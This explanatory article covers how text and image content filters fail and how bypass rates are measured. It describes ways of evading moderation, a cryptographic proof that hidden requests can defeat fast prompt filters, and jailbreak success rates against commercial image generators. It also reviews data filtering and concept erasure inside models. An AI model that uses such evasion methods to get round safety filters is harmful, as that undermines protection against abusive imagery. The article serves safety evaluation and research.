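Word filters are much older than image generators, and they too can block harmless text and miss banned text. *AOL censors British town's name!* (Feather, April 1996) relayed a complaint from a man from Scunthorpe, in the north of England, who couldn't register with AOL because the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscenity. According to Tedium (2016), customer support told one user that for AOL's purposes the town was now called "Sconthorpe". AOL's own staff had got round the filter by changing one letter, and anyone trying to post the obscenity could have done the same.

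Engineers now call this the Scunthorpe problem. Matching whole words solves the original case, but not cases where the blocked word itself has an innocent use. In 2003, members of the British Parliament found that a new spam filter was blocking emails about the Sexual Offences Bill, which they were then debating. It also blocked emails in Welsh because it did not recognise the language.

Operators can add exceptions, but only for cases that someone has already noticed. The problem persists. In October 2026, the games publisher Chaosium gave it as a main reason for renaming a fictional god whose old name contains a racial slur.

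Examples of content that filters miss come from social media. Users of the early internet were already replacing letters with digits and symbols, and according to *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (2022), altered spellings became a more prominent way to evade moderation during the COVID-19 pandemic. The paper reproduces five disguised forms of the Spanish word for "vaccine". *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) sorts users' methods into non-letter characters, recombined parts of words, substituted words, changes of sound and changes of spelling. Its examples include words for being gay, so people also use coded language to discuss lawful subjects that they expect a filter to suppress.

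Instagram provides the clearest evidence of users adapting to a list of banned words. It banned searches for several tags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. *#thyghgapp* (2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that the communities had adopted altered spellings of the moderated tags. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) reported that posts under these spellings mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community. The ban did not end the discussion, but it may not have caused this difference, since the people most committed to the subject may also have been the most willing to learn a new spelling. The Georgia Tech researchers suggested leaving the tags searchable and showing links to help organisations.

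Evading a filter on an image generator differs from evading moderation on social media in two ways. A code on social media has to spread before it is useful, so moderators can find it and add it to a list, whereas a user of an image generator needs no audience and can use wording that nobody else has ever typed. A community can also agree that any word stands for a forbidden one, but a generator has only the associations it learned in training. Descriptions therefore tend to work better than codes on image generators, and they are harder to list.

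### Why adding words does not settle it

A longer blocklist helps against people who type the obvious word, and many blocklists could be longer. The blocklist for *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a collection of tests for image generators, had only 20 terms for bloody content but 440 for logos. Names of brands and politicians suit a list fairly well because each has a limited number of common forms.

Spelling variations alone can defeat an attempt to list every banned word. If each letter of a six-letter word has two recognisable look-alikes, the word has 3⁶ = 729 possible spellings, even without added spaces or swapped letters. A program can catch many of these by converting look-alike characters back into letters or by comparing how words sound, but looser matching brings back the Scunthorpe problem. In 2008, a sound-based filter on the free wireless service in Whakatāne, New Zealand, blocked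 searches for the town's name because its first syllable resembled an English obscenity.

Visual synonyms are harder to blocklist because they use everyday words. Suppose 10,000 prompts a day contain a common phrase, and 50 of those come from people who want a prohibited picture. Blocking the phrase stops those 50 prompts but also 9,950 lawful ones, and the people who sent the 50 can then describe the scene another way. Huang and colleagues consider a complete list of visual synonyms impractical because people can keep inventing new ones. They also warn that suppressing the shared visual features inside the model damages harmless pictures that look similar.

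An embedding filter or a language model avoids some of this work by generalising from the entries or the policy. But both still rely on the text, so they can't distinguish between two users who type the same sentence for different reasons.

### What cryptographers have proved

All of these failures could be faults of particular filters, which a better design might correct. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an efficient filter can always be built. The paper is about language models and does not discuss image generators.

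In this setting, a filter checks prompts before they reach a language model. The filter's developers can train it by sending prompts to the model and observing the answers, but the filter has no access to the model's weights when in use. It must accept nearly all prompts from an innocent source, so it can't block everything. It must also run much faster than the model.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which a person can create quickly but which anyone else can solve only through a long series of steps. Extra computers do not help, because each step needs the result of the one before. In the standard version, the creator multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and picks a starting number r. The solution is what remains after squaring r a total of t times and dividing by n:

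r^(2ᵗ) mod n

In a toy example, p = 7, q = 11, n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. A solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77, and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The creator knows p and q and can take a shortcut. The exponent 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, n is far too large for the solver to find p and q. Cryptographers assume that no other shortcut exists. They have not proved this, but they have built time-lock puzzles on several different hard problems, including one that they expect to withstand quantum computers.

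Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to hide a harmful request. They encode the puzzle in the random choices used to compose an ordinary-looking prompt. The model in their proof recovers those choices, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one.

The theorem therefore states that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a way of writing harmful prompts for it that defeats every filter running significantly faster than the model. The conference version, in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), also assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. "Significantly faster" means that if the model takes t steps, the filter's number of steps grows more slowly than t^ε,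 for some fixed ε between 0 and 1. If ε were ½, for instance, a model taking a million steps would correspond to a filter taking about a thousand.

The 2025 version includes two stronger results that cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for a practical computation. These results no longer need time-lock puzzles, but they require the model either to share a secret key with malicious users or to publish a key that they can use.

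Ball and colleagues extended the argument to filters that rewrite a prompt instead of blocking it. If the filter may make only certain kinds of edit, and a hidden watermark can survive those edits, then a hidden request can too. They also proved a result for output filters that holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. This result applies only to harm that the filter cannot readily determine from the answer. They acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

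### Does the theorem apply to image generators?

The theorem does not show that any given deployed model is open to attack, as Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Greg Gluch, who coauthored the theorem. The proof constructs a new, malicious model around the original one, and only the new model is certain to unlock the hidden request. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem by presenting the result as holding for any filter-based system and any future technology.

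Ball and colleagues concede that their model may seem contrived. They reply that an outside body imposing a filter without access to a model's weights needs one that works for every model, so a single counterexample rules out a general guarantee. They add that weaknesses that looked artificial in cryptography have led to real thefts, such as the loss of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2016. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers inspired by the theorem have since used a much simpler form of concealment to get prohibited answers from several commercial chatbots.

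The first reply matters less for a company that runs both the image generator and the filter, since it can inspect the weights and train the two together. The required gap in computing time is also uncertain. The language model that Liu and colleagues tested as a filter checked a prompt in under half a second, while Stable Diffusion takes seconds to draw a picture. This modest constant ratio is not the kind of gap the theorem describes.

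The generator would also have to solve the puzzle. A model such as Stable Diffusion doesn't learn from ordinary training to recover a concealed message and carry out a long calculation. The theorem's logic would apply to an image model built to do so, but that ability would be a deliberate back door.

Systems in which a language model reasons about the request before generating an image come closer to the theorem's setting, because the language model might decode something that a small prompt filter could not. If the model then passes a plain description to the image tool, a second filter can check the decoded text. OpenAI has a check at that point. The malicious model in the proof need not reveal the decoded text, but an honest model that a user has tricked may well reveal it.

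The result on output filtering is the least applicable to image generators. Nudity and gore are visible in the finished picture, so they mostly fall under the exception for harm that is easy to recognise. It is harder to tell whether a realistic photograph deceives people, but mainly because the filter lacks information. More computing time would not supply that information, and the failure can be explained without cryptography.

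Marinov and Fitzgerald sum up the lecture by saying that "safety cannot be bolted on" by a filter substantially weaker than the model. This is a sound warning, even for images, against promising that a lightweight prompt filter will stop every possible request. But we can infer little about everyday use from the theorem, because it concerns the worst case, in which both the prompt and the model are designed to defeat the filter. A person who types "red liquid" relies only on associations that the generator learned from ordinary captioned pictures. How often this works depends on the filter, generator and wording, and only tests can measure it.

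## How often does rewording succeed in tests?

Published success rates for reworded prompts range from 0% to 100%, and one method scored 0% on one generator and 100% on another. Some of this spread arises because some systems are better protected than others. The rest comes from differences in what researchers count as an attempt, what they count as a success and who judges the pictures.

### What a bypass rate counts

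A bypass rate is the share of attempts that yield a prohibited image. Some studies instead count a success as soon as a prompt passes the filter. This can only raise the rate, because a prompt that passes may still produce a harmless image.

Studies also differ in how many tries they allow. The same prompt may fail three times and succeed on the fourth. Many researchers therefore request several pictures per prompt and count the prompt as a success if any picture is prohibited. Others divide the number of prohibited pictures by the number requested.

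Suppose a researcher rewords 100 prohibited requests and sends each one to a service five times. The prompt filter passes 80 of them. A classifier flags at least one picture from 48 of the prompts, but human reviewers confirm a violation for only 24. Those 24 prompts produce 40 prohibited pictures out of 500 attempts.

| What the researcher counts | Successes | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that pass the prompt filter | 80 of 100 | 80% |
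| Prompts with at least one picture that the classifier flags | 48 of 100 | 48% |
| Prompts with at least one picture that people judge prohibited | 24 of 100 | 24% |
| Single attempts that yield a picture people judge prohibited | 40 of 500 | 8% |

The researcher could truthfully report a success rate of 80% or 8%. The 80% is the success rate against the prompt filter alone. A user has an 8% chance of success in a single try with one of these prompts, and a 24% chance in five tries.

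A success rate for several tries can't, in general, be converted into a rate for one. Suppose that 10% of the pictures in a test are prohibited. If every prompt has the same 10% chance on each try, ten tries will produce at least one prohibited picture for about 65% of the prompts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If a tenth of the prompts always succeed and the others never do, ten tries will still succeed for only 10% of the prompts.

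Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, saw something similar in language models. They ran 100 harmful prompts and varied a setting that controls how random the answers are. The average success rate on a single try hardly changed except at the highest settings, but the distribution of success rates across the prompts changed a great deal. They argue that many published comparisons of success rates are unsound, like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and each study measures it accurately.

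The accuracy of a measured success rate depends largely on who or what judges the results. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that existing automated judges significantly overstated the success of attacks on chatbots compared with human judges. In *JailbreakDiffBench*, Jin, Weng and colleagues (2025) wrote that the robustness of image generators was difficult to assess partly because there was no standard test.

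### Filters tested on their own

The synonym tests that Liu and colleagues ran in 2024 avoid the problem of judging pictures, because they measured only whether a filter classified a prompt correctly. Their accuracy figures understate how much the synonyms helped, though. Half the prompts in each test were harmless, so

accuracy = (recall + share of harmless prompts allowed) / 2

The plain-wording and synonym tests used the same harmless prompts, so any change in accuracy between them came from recall. The blocklist of 578 concepts lost 25.6 percentage points of accuracy, so its recall fell by twice as much, about 51 points. The recall of the 145-concept blocklist fell by about 83 points. Since recall cannot start above 100%, this list caught at most about 17% of the harmful prompts with synonyms. Latent Guard's recall fell by 8 points, and the language model's rose by about 3.

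These results are dated for the language model, which was small even then. They are still a fair guide to blocklists, because a program that matches letters works the same way today.

Liu and colleagues also tested how well the filters prevented inappropriate pictures. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate a picture for each prompt in two existing collections, substituted a blank image wherever the filter had blocked the prompt, and used two automated classifiers to detect inappropriate pictures. With the blocklist, the classifiers flagged 31.5% of the pictures from one collection and 27.8% from the other. The rates were 13.8% and 13.3% with the language model, and 2.9% and 6.6% with Latent Guard. This measure ignores harmless prompts blocked by mistake, so a filter that blocked every prompt would have scored 0%. Latent Guard misclassified about 21% and 30% of the prompts in these collections.

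Trained classifiers have also done better than older filters. In *DiffGuard*, El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues (2024) trained a prompt filter on about 250,000 texts and reported 8% higher precision and 14% higher recall than four competing filters. Their examples of prohibited text came from image captions, Wikipedia comments, parents' guides to films and the titles of violent videos. People who type requests into an image generator may write quite differently, especially after a filter has refused them.

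*T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a benchmark from October 2025, can be used to compare prompt filters with image filters. Its 6,432 prompts cover 14 categories, from explicit pornography to company logos. The researchers took prompts from existing collections or had GPT-4o write them, then used language models to reword each one to state the prohibited content clearly. They kept a prompt only if two recent generators produced that content from it.

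In one test of filters, Stable Diffusion 1.4 made two pictures for each prompt, and the prompt counted as a success if either picture was prohibited. A small model that takes in both text and pictures judged the results, using a description of the element to look for in each prompt's pictures. In a separate check, this model recognised 91.8% of the prohibited pictures.

The four filters were a keyword list, a trained text classifier, an image classifier for sexual content, and Q16, an image classifier for inappropriate content in general. The table shows the share of prompts that still produced a prohibited picture, for five of the categories and on average.

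| Category | No filter | Keyword list | Text classifier | Sexual-content image classifier | Q16 image classifier | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 97.6% | 2.1% | 1.3% | 17.2% | 83.4% | 0% |
| Bloody content | 67.6% | 11.6% | 26.1% | 67.0% | 18.0% | 11.2% |
| Drug crimes | 74.1% | 1.0% | 2.8% | 72.6% | 24.7% | 1.0% |
| Company logos | 73.7% | 2.3% | 62.7% | 73.7% | 72.0% | 2.3% |
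| Political figures | 91.4% | 17.8% | 30.7% | 91.2% | 75.7% | 17.7% |
| Average of all 14 | 79.0% | 11.9% | 17.0% | 66.2% | 51.0% | 8.9% |

The image classifiers have opposite strengths. On the benchmark's own prohibited pictures, the classifier for sexual content recognised 97.8% of the explicit ones but only 2.2% of the bloody ones, while Q16 recognised 10.5% of the explicit ones and 88.5% of the bloody ones. Their averages, 17.1% and 47.9%, are low mainly because the benchmark includes subjects that neither classifier was built for, such as logos.

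The keyword list detected 92.9% of the prompts, which would make it the best of the four. But its compilers had drawn the words from the same 6,432 prompts, taking the 20 most frequent risky words in most categories and every name in the categories for politicians, logos and cartoon characters. The result therefore measures how well a list works against requests that its compilers have already read. It is also hard to reconcile with the table, because the list supposedly detected 99.8% of the prompts about political figures, yet 17.8% of those prompts still produced a prohibited picture.

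Two other features of the benchmark inflate the scores of prompt filters. The compilers made the wording as clear as possible, and they included no harmless prompts, so blocking too much did not lower a filter's score.

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* also applied five published methods of altering prompts. Each of the four filters let more prohibited pictures through under at least one method. The method that did well against the keyword list did worst of the five against the text classifier, so a single bypass rate for "rewording" would depend heavily on which filter and which kind of rewording the researcher paired.

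### Whole services

A test of a hosted service measures the combined effect of its prompt filters, its image filters, and any training the generator received not to draw certain content.

In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) reported success rates of up to 74.47% for attacks that used only ordinary language. The highest rate was on an early version of Stable Diffusion, with four pictures per prompt and Q16 scoring the results. Rates on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen were about 49% to 74%. They judged success using automated safety checkers and their own inspection.

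Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) report much lower figures in *RISE*, a study from the AI firm White Circle. They based their measurements on about 1,300 pictures that members of their own team had labelled as harmless or weak, borderline, or explicit violations. Only explicit violations counted as successes.

The labellers had little guidance and often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.46 and 0.57 for nudity, depending on the service, and only 0.24 for hateful pictures on DALL·E 3. Researchers who label the output of their own method also have a reason to judge it favourably, though counting borderline pictures as failures lowers the measured success rate.

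Kharlapenko and colleagues used the labels to check the automated judges that earlier studies had relied on. NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector, found only 4–8% of the confirmed violations on what they call hardened targets. Their detailed results vary more, with 5% on Google's Nano Banana 2, 8% on DALL·E 3, 12% on an earlier Google model and 24% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. These percentages are based on small numbers of pictures. The 5% is one out of 22, and the 8% is four out of 53.

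NudeNet detects only nudity, as El Khader and colleagues point out, and nudity was the subject of this test. It found 55% of the violations from Leonardo.ai, a more permissive service. The difference makes sense because a strict service's output filter has already removed the pictures that are easiest to recognise, so a detector that looks for similar features will miss most of what remains.

Other judges erred in the opposite direction. The next table covers 189 pictures from DALL·E 3, 53 of which people confirmed as explicit nudity. InternVL2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are general-purpose models that accept pictures as input. Gemini used strict written criteria that Kharlapenko and colleagues had refined in trial runs. The last column is calculated from the other two.

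| Judge | Confirmed violations it found | Share of its flags that were correct | Pictures it flagged (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 8% | 67% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 67% | 55 |
| Q16 | 57% | 27% | 110 |
| InternVL2 | 79% | 35% | 120 |

The same set of pictures therefore contains six successes or 120, depending on the judge. The sample deliberately includes many suspicious pictures, so these counts are not bypass rates. Gemini's total is close to the human total, but partly because its misses and false alarms cancel out. Gemini's results are also sensitive to its threshold. On a slightly different set of DALL·E 3 pictures, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 cut the share of violations it found from 77% to 9%.

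A poor judge can distort the prompts a method produces as well as its score. Many automated methods adjust their prompts to get pictures that the judge flags, so if the judge flags harmless pictures, the method learns to produce those. Kharlapenko and colleagues reran three such methods and scored the output with both the kind of judge each method normally uses and Gemini. One run's success rate was 100% with its usual judge and 0% with Gemini, while another's count of successful prompts fell from 55 out of 75 to five.

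The third run, on DALL·E 3, had succeeded with 17 of 33 prompts (52%) according to NudeNet. Gemini accepted three of 990 pictures, or 0.3%. Comparing these percentages exaggerates the drop, because one counts prompts and the other counts pictures. Three pictures can come from at most three prompts, so the share of successful prompts still fell sharply, from 52% to at most 9%.

The choice of generator can matter more. Three further methods had published success rates of 96% to 100% on older open models, and Kharlapenko and colleagues obtained 92% to 100% when they repeated those tests. On DALL·E 3, all three methods fell to 0%. The choice of judge cannot explain this drop, because the methods' own judges also found no successes.

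These reruns may have been weaker than the originals. For two of the three methods, Kharlapenko and colleagues had to use a different language model, because the models they could reach through public services now refuse to do the rewriting. Services also block prompts that have become known, so a method that worked on DALL·E 3 when its inventors published it may no longer work.

In the clearest experiment on filters, Kharlapenko and colleagues ran an open model, FLUX.2, behind OpenAI's moderation tools and changed only the threshold at which the output filter blocked sexual content. At a lax threshold of 0.85, three versions of the older methods succeeded with 2.9%, 8.3% and 13.0% of their pictures. At a threshold of 0.05, all three success rates fell to 0%, and they stayed there when the researchers retrained the methods against the stricter filter.

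Finding zero successes does not rule out a low success rate. Two of the three versions were tested with only 75 prompts and five rewrites of each, or 375 pictures. If the true rate were 0.8%, a test of that size would still find no successes about one time in 20. Kharlapenko and colleagues' own method still worked at the strict setting with 4.75% of its prompts, according to Gemini. The experiment measured only the prohibited pictures that got through, so it does not show how many harmless ones a threshold of 0.05 would block.

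On the hosted services, their method reached a human-verified success rate for nudity of 13.33% on DALL·E 3, 9.47% on Nano Banana 2 and 3.27% on GPT-Image-2. Each prompt had three tries, so the rate for a single picture on DALL·E 3 must lie between 4.4%, if every successful prompt worked only once, and 13.3%, if every one worked all three times. Without the human check, the DALL·E 3 figure would have been 24.44%, based on Gemini's scores.

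### Why the figures conflict

Reported success rates of 74% and 3% can both be accurate because they come from tests with different generators, kinds of content, judges and rules for counting.

Counting several tries accounts for a modest part of the gap. When Mustafa and colleagues allowed one picture per prompt instead of four, their bypass rate fell from 74.47% to 54.95%. The choice of generator accounts for more of it. Stable Diffusion 1.4 with no filter produced a prohibited picture for 79% of the plainly worded prompts in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*. The two studies used different prompts and judges, but a bypass rate in the seventies on such an old model is probably close to the rate at which it produces prohibited pictures without a filter.

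The measured success rate also depends on what judges the pictures. In the labels that Kharlapenko and colleagues collected, Q16 found every picture of graphic violence on three services, but only about a quarter of the pictures it flagged for violence were real violations. The labelled pictures included many near misses, so Q16 may be more accurate on an older model's output, but a peak success rate based on Q16 probably still includes some pictures that people would not count as violations.

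The high rates on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen are harder to explain. Mustafa and colleagues concede that their judging may not match the services' policies or human opinion, and they tested a mixture of sexual, violent and other content. They also report 150 attempts for each rate, but four of their 20 rates for these services, including 63.00%, do not correspond to a whole number of successes. Either the number of attempts varied or some attempts counted as half a success. Nobody appears to have relabelled their pictures by a stricter standard, so the true rates may not be close to those of Kharlapenko and colleagues.

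The disagreement is smaller outside nudity. The maximum of 13% in the abstract of *RISE* covers only nudity. Kharlapenko and colleagues also tested four other categories and found much higher results in some of them.

| Category | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
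| Hateful or dehumanising content | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

People verified all the successes for nudity and for self-injury on DALL·E 3. Kharlapenko and colleagues estimated the other figures by multiplying the success rate based on Gemini's flags by the share of those flags that proved correct in a labelled sample. For violence on Nano Banana 2, for example, the rate was 54.9% and 38% of the flags were correct, which gives 20.9%. This method is rough and tends to give estimates that are too low, because it ignores violations that Gemini missed and applies a correction for single pictures to prompts that had three chances each. For hate and suicide on the two newer services, the correction also depends on one person's labels for 30 high-scoring pictures per category and service.

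Despite these uncertainties, the differences between categories are large enough to matter. GPT-Image-2 had the lowest bypass rate for nudity but almost the highest for hateful content. A service described as "hard to bypass" may therefore be hard to bypass only for nudity.

### Blocklists, older models and current services

The evidence consistently shows that blocklists catch most requests that use their listed words and few that don't. The best result, 92.9%, came from a list written by people who had access to the test prompts. The worst came from prompts using synonyms that a language model could supply in seconds. These rates measure only the filter. The number of prohibited pictures produced also depends on the generator and on any check after it.

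Bypass rates on older open models are high, often above 70%, but they don't predict rates on hosted services well, because prompts that succeed on one system often fail on another. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried 2,048 prompts that other researchers had developed against an early Stable Diffusion model with added filters. About 0.8% worked on DALL·E 3, by Gemini's count, and none worked on GPT-Image-2. The rates also matter little for the open models themselves, because users can remove the filter.

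Success rates vary too much across the hosted services of 2026 for a single figure to describe them. For nudity, human-verified rates ranged from 3.27% on GPT-Image-2 to 40.1% on Leonardo.ai. The Leonardo.ai rate may be an underestimate, because it comes from the early search stage of the test, before Kharlapenko and colleagues had settled on the most effective prompts.

None of the figures measures how often ordinary users succeed. Before the final measurements, the automated search sent 2,500 requests each to DALL·E 3, Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-2 to find out what worked. Someone who rewords a refused prompt once or twice would presumably do worse, but a determined person can keep trying. With prompts as effective as those that had a 3.27% success rate on GPT-Image-2, a user would have an even chance of at least one success after about 21 prompts, or 63 pictures, if the prompts succeed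 independently and the service does not suspend the account first.

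## Does safety built into the model hold up better?

The main argument for building safety into the model is that users can reword a request until a filter fails to recognise it, but no wording should help if the generator never learned to draw the picture. This assumes that developers can create such a gap in the model's abilities and that the gap lasts after release.

### Filtering the training data

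In 2022 OpenAI described how it removed violent and sexual pictures from the hundreds of millions of captioned images used to train DALL·E 2. For each category, it wrote a definition, gathered a few hundred examples and counterexamples, and trained an image classifier on them.

OpenAI then improved the classifiers in two ways. To reduce false positives, it set the threshold low enough to catch nearly all prohibited pictures, along with many harmless ones, and had people label what the classifier flagged. This could not reveal the prohibited pictures that a classifier missed, so OpenAI also trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data and noted which prohibited pictures they tended to miss. It then searched the unlabelled collection for similar pictures and had people label those too.

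The final filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed pictures did not break OpenAI's rules. The company accepted this loss because teaching a model more later is much easier than making it forget something.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on the full data and the other on the filtered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit and graphic content when prompted for it, though OpenAI did not publish how much less. It also produced fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced mostly men, while the filtered version produced almost only men.

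This happened because filtering had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, but "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased. The ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by only about 9%, so a modest shift across all captions can accompany a much larger shift for a particular prompt.

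OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. In its example, a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two cats then remain for every dog, and counting each dog twice restores the balance. For real pictures, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and set

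weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, the picture's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier, because a perfect one would have learned exactly which pictures the filter removes and given every surviving picture the same weight. The weak one detects only broad types of picture that the filter has made less common.

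After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original values. When OpenAI trained the filtered GLIDE further with these weights, its pictures for the biased prompts became much more similar to those of the unfiltered version.

### What a filtered model can still draw

The main objection to data filtering is that a generator can combine things it learned separately, and the most serious case is sexual images of children. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, explain that removing abuse images from the data is not enough, because a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult sexual content may combine the two. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend removing children from any dataset that contains adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI,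 Meta and Google have pledged to follow the organisations' recommendations.

Creţu and colleagues tested whether removing pictures of children from the training data would work, using a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for the prohibited combination. They first compared more than 20 automated ways of detecting children in captioned pictures. In one test, the best method found 93.9% of the pictures with a child, but also flagged 35% of those without one. On a dataset of about 2.3 million pictures, it removed 27.2%, although only about 7% showed children. Roughly three quarters of the removed pictures had no child in them. An estimated 9,800 pictures of children remained, and at the same rate millions would remain in a dataset of billions.

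Creţu and colleagues then trained generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two datasets, keeping everything else the same, and had people judge the results. Filtering made the combination harder to produce, but at most 12 prompts still produced it with high probability. The children from the filtered models looked at least six years older than those from the unfiltered ones. Filtering also damaged lawful uses, making the models worse at drawing playgrounds and less likely to show young women for the prompts "woman" and "mother".

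These generators were small by commercial standards. Glasses may also be easier or harder to combine with a child than the content the filter is meant to prevent. Larger datasets would probably make the filter less effective, because the same detection rate would miss more pictures and a larger model would generalise better from them.

Stricter filtering of the training data can succeed. Creţu and colleagues mention an earlier model trained without any pictures of people, whose developers could not get it to draw a person with any prompt they tried. Few users would want such a generator, and removing violence this way would be harder still. A model trained without pictures of wounds will still have learned about people, floors and red liquid, and people use image generators to combine familiar things in new ways.

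Schramowski and colleagues give another reason not to remove all inappropriate material from the training data. They argue that a model that has learned what such material looks like can use that knowledge to avoid generating it.

### Steering away from a concept

Safe Latent Diffusion, the method that Schramowski and colleagues built on this idea, falls between a filter and a weight-level measure because it steers the sampling process. With the safety term G written out, the noise estimate at each step is

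N₀ + s × (Nₚ − N₀ − G), where G = μ × (Nᵤ − N₀)

As before, N₀ is the noise estimate without a prompt, Nₚ is the estimate with the user's prompt, and s sets the prompt's strength. Nᵤ is the estimate for a written list of unwanted themes, so Nᵤ − N₀ is the direction in which those themes would push the picture.

The factor μ decides where to push back, and how hard, for each number in the compressed picture separately. It is zero wherever Nₚ exceeds Nᵤ by at least a small threshold. Everywhere else it is

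μ = min(1, k × |Nₚ − Nᵤ|)

where k is usually in the hundreds or thousands, so that μ quickly reaches its cap of 1. (The published formula has a maximum in place of the minimum, but the explanation beside it describes a cap.)

Suppose at one position N₀ is 0.1, Nₚ is 0.3 and Nᵤ is 0.4, with s = 5 and k = 1,000. Without the safety term, the result is 0.1 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.1. With it, μ is 1 and G is 0.3, so the result is 0.1 + 5 × (0.2 − 0.3) = −0.4, which points away from the unwanted themes. The stronger settings also add a running average of earlier values of G, which helps remove content that fills much of the picture.

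To test the method, Schramowski and colleagues compiled a collection called Inappropriate Image Prompts, or I2P. They searched lexica.art, which stores prompts people have used with Stable Diffusion, for 26 keywords and phrases related to hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They took up to 250 prompts for each keyword or phrase and had 4,703 after removing duplicates.

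The search matched pictures with keywords, so many of the prompts do not mention what they tend to produce. An automated service for detecting toxic language flagged only 1.5% of them, and its scores correlated only weakly (0.22) with how often a prompt led to inappropriate pictures. Other prompt filters might do better, since this service looks for rude language rather than requests for nudity. Still, I2P largely tests what happens when a prompt's wording gives little sign of inappropriate content.

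Schramowski and colleagues generated ten pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted a picture as inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. They also measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. A lower FID is better.

| Setting | Inappropriate pictures | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 39% | 14.43 |
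| Weak | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 9% | 18.76 |

The remaining 9% may consist largely of false alarms, because the classifiers wrongly flagged harmless pictures at about that rate. The loss of quality is harder to judge. In a user study, 62% to 64% of judgements at every setting rated the steered pictures at least as good as the originals. But other researchers measured FID at 18.71 on the medium setting and 25.29 on the maximum, both worse than the published figures.

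### Training the steering into the weights

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) used similar arithmetic in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* to change the model permanently. Their concept-erasure method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the name of the concept and no pictures.

ESD starts with two copies of the generator. One stays frozen, and the other continues training. The second copy produces a half-finished picture for the concept's name, such as "nudity". The frozen copy estimates the noise in that picture twice, once without a prompt (N₀) and once with the concept's name (Nₑ). The target for the second copy is then

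N₀ − η × (Nₑ − N₀)

N₀ is the original model's output with no instructions, and Nₑ − N₀ is what the concept's name adds. Ordinary guidance amplifies this difference, but here the minus sign reverses it, and η sets how strongly. If N₀ is 0.1 and Nₑ is 0.4, the target is −0.2 when η = 1 and −0.8 when η = 3.

According to *FlowErase-RL* (2026), a later paper that uses ESD as a baseline for its own method, training minimises the average of

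‖M − [N₀ − η × (Nₑ − N₀)]‖²

where M is the second copy's own estimate when the prompt names the concept. After 1,000 small updates, the second copy responds to the name by moving away from the concept, and the developers can discard the frozen copy. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version for flow-matching models, a newer design in which the network predicts a velocity from noise towards the picture instead of the noise itself.

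The effect depends on which weights the training changes. One variant, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the network. It removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and has little effect on other painters. The other variant, ESD-u, changes the remaining layers, which contribute to a visual concept even if the prompt does not mention it. It also removes traces of Van Gogh from other artists' styles. Gandikota and colleagues chose ESD-u to erase nudity because they wanted it to work regardless of the prompt's wording.

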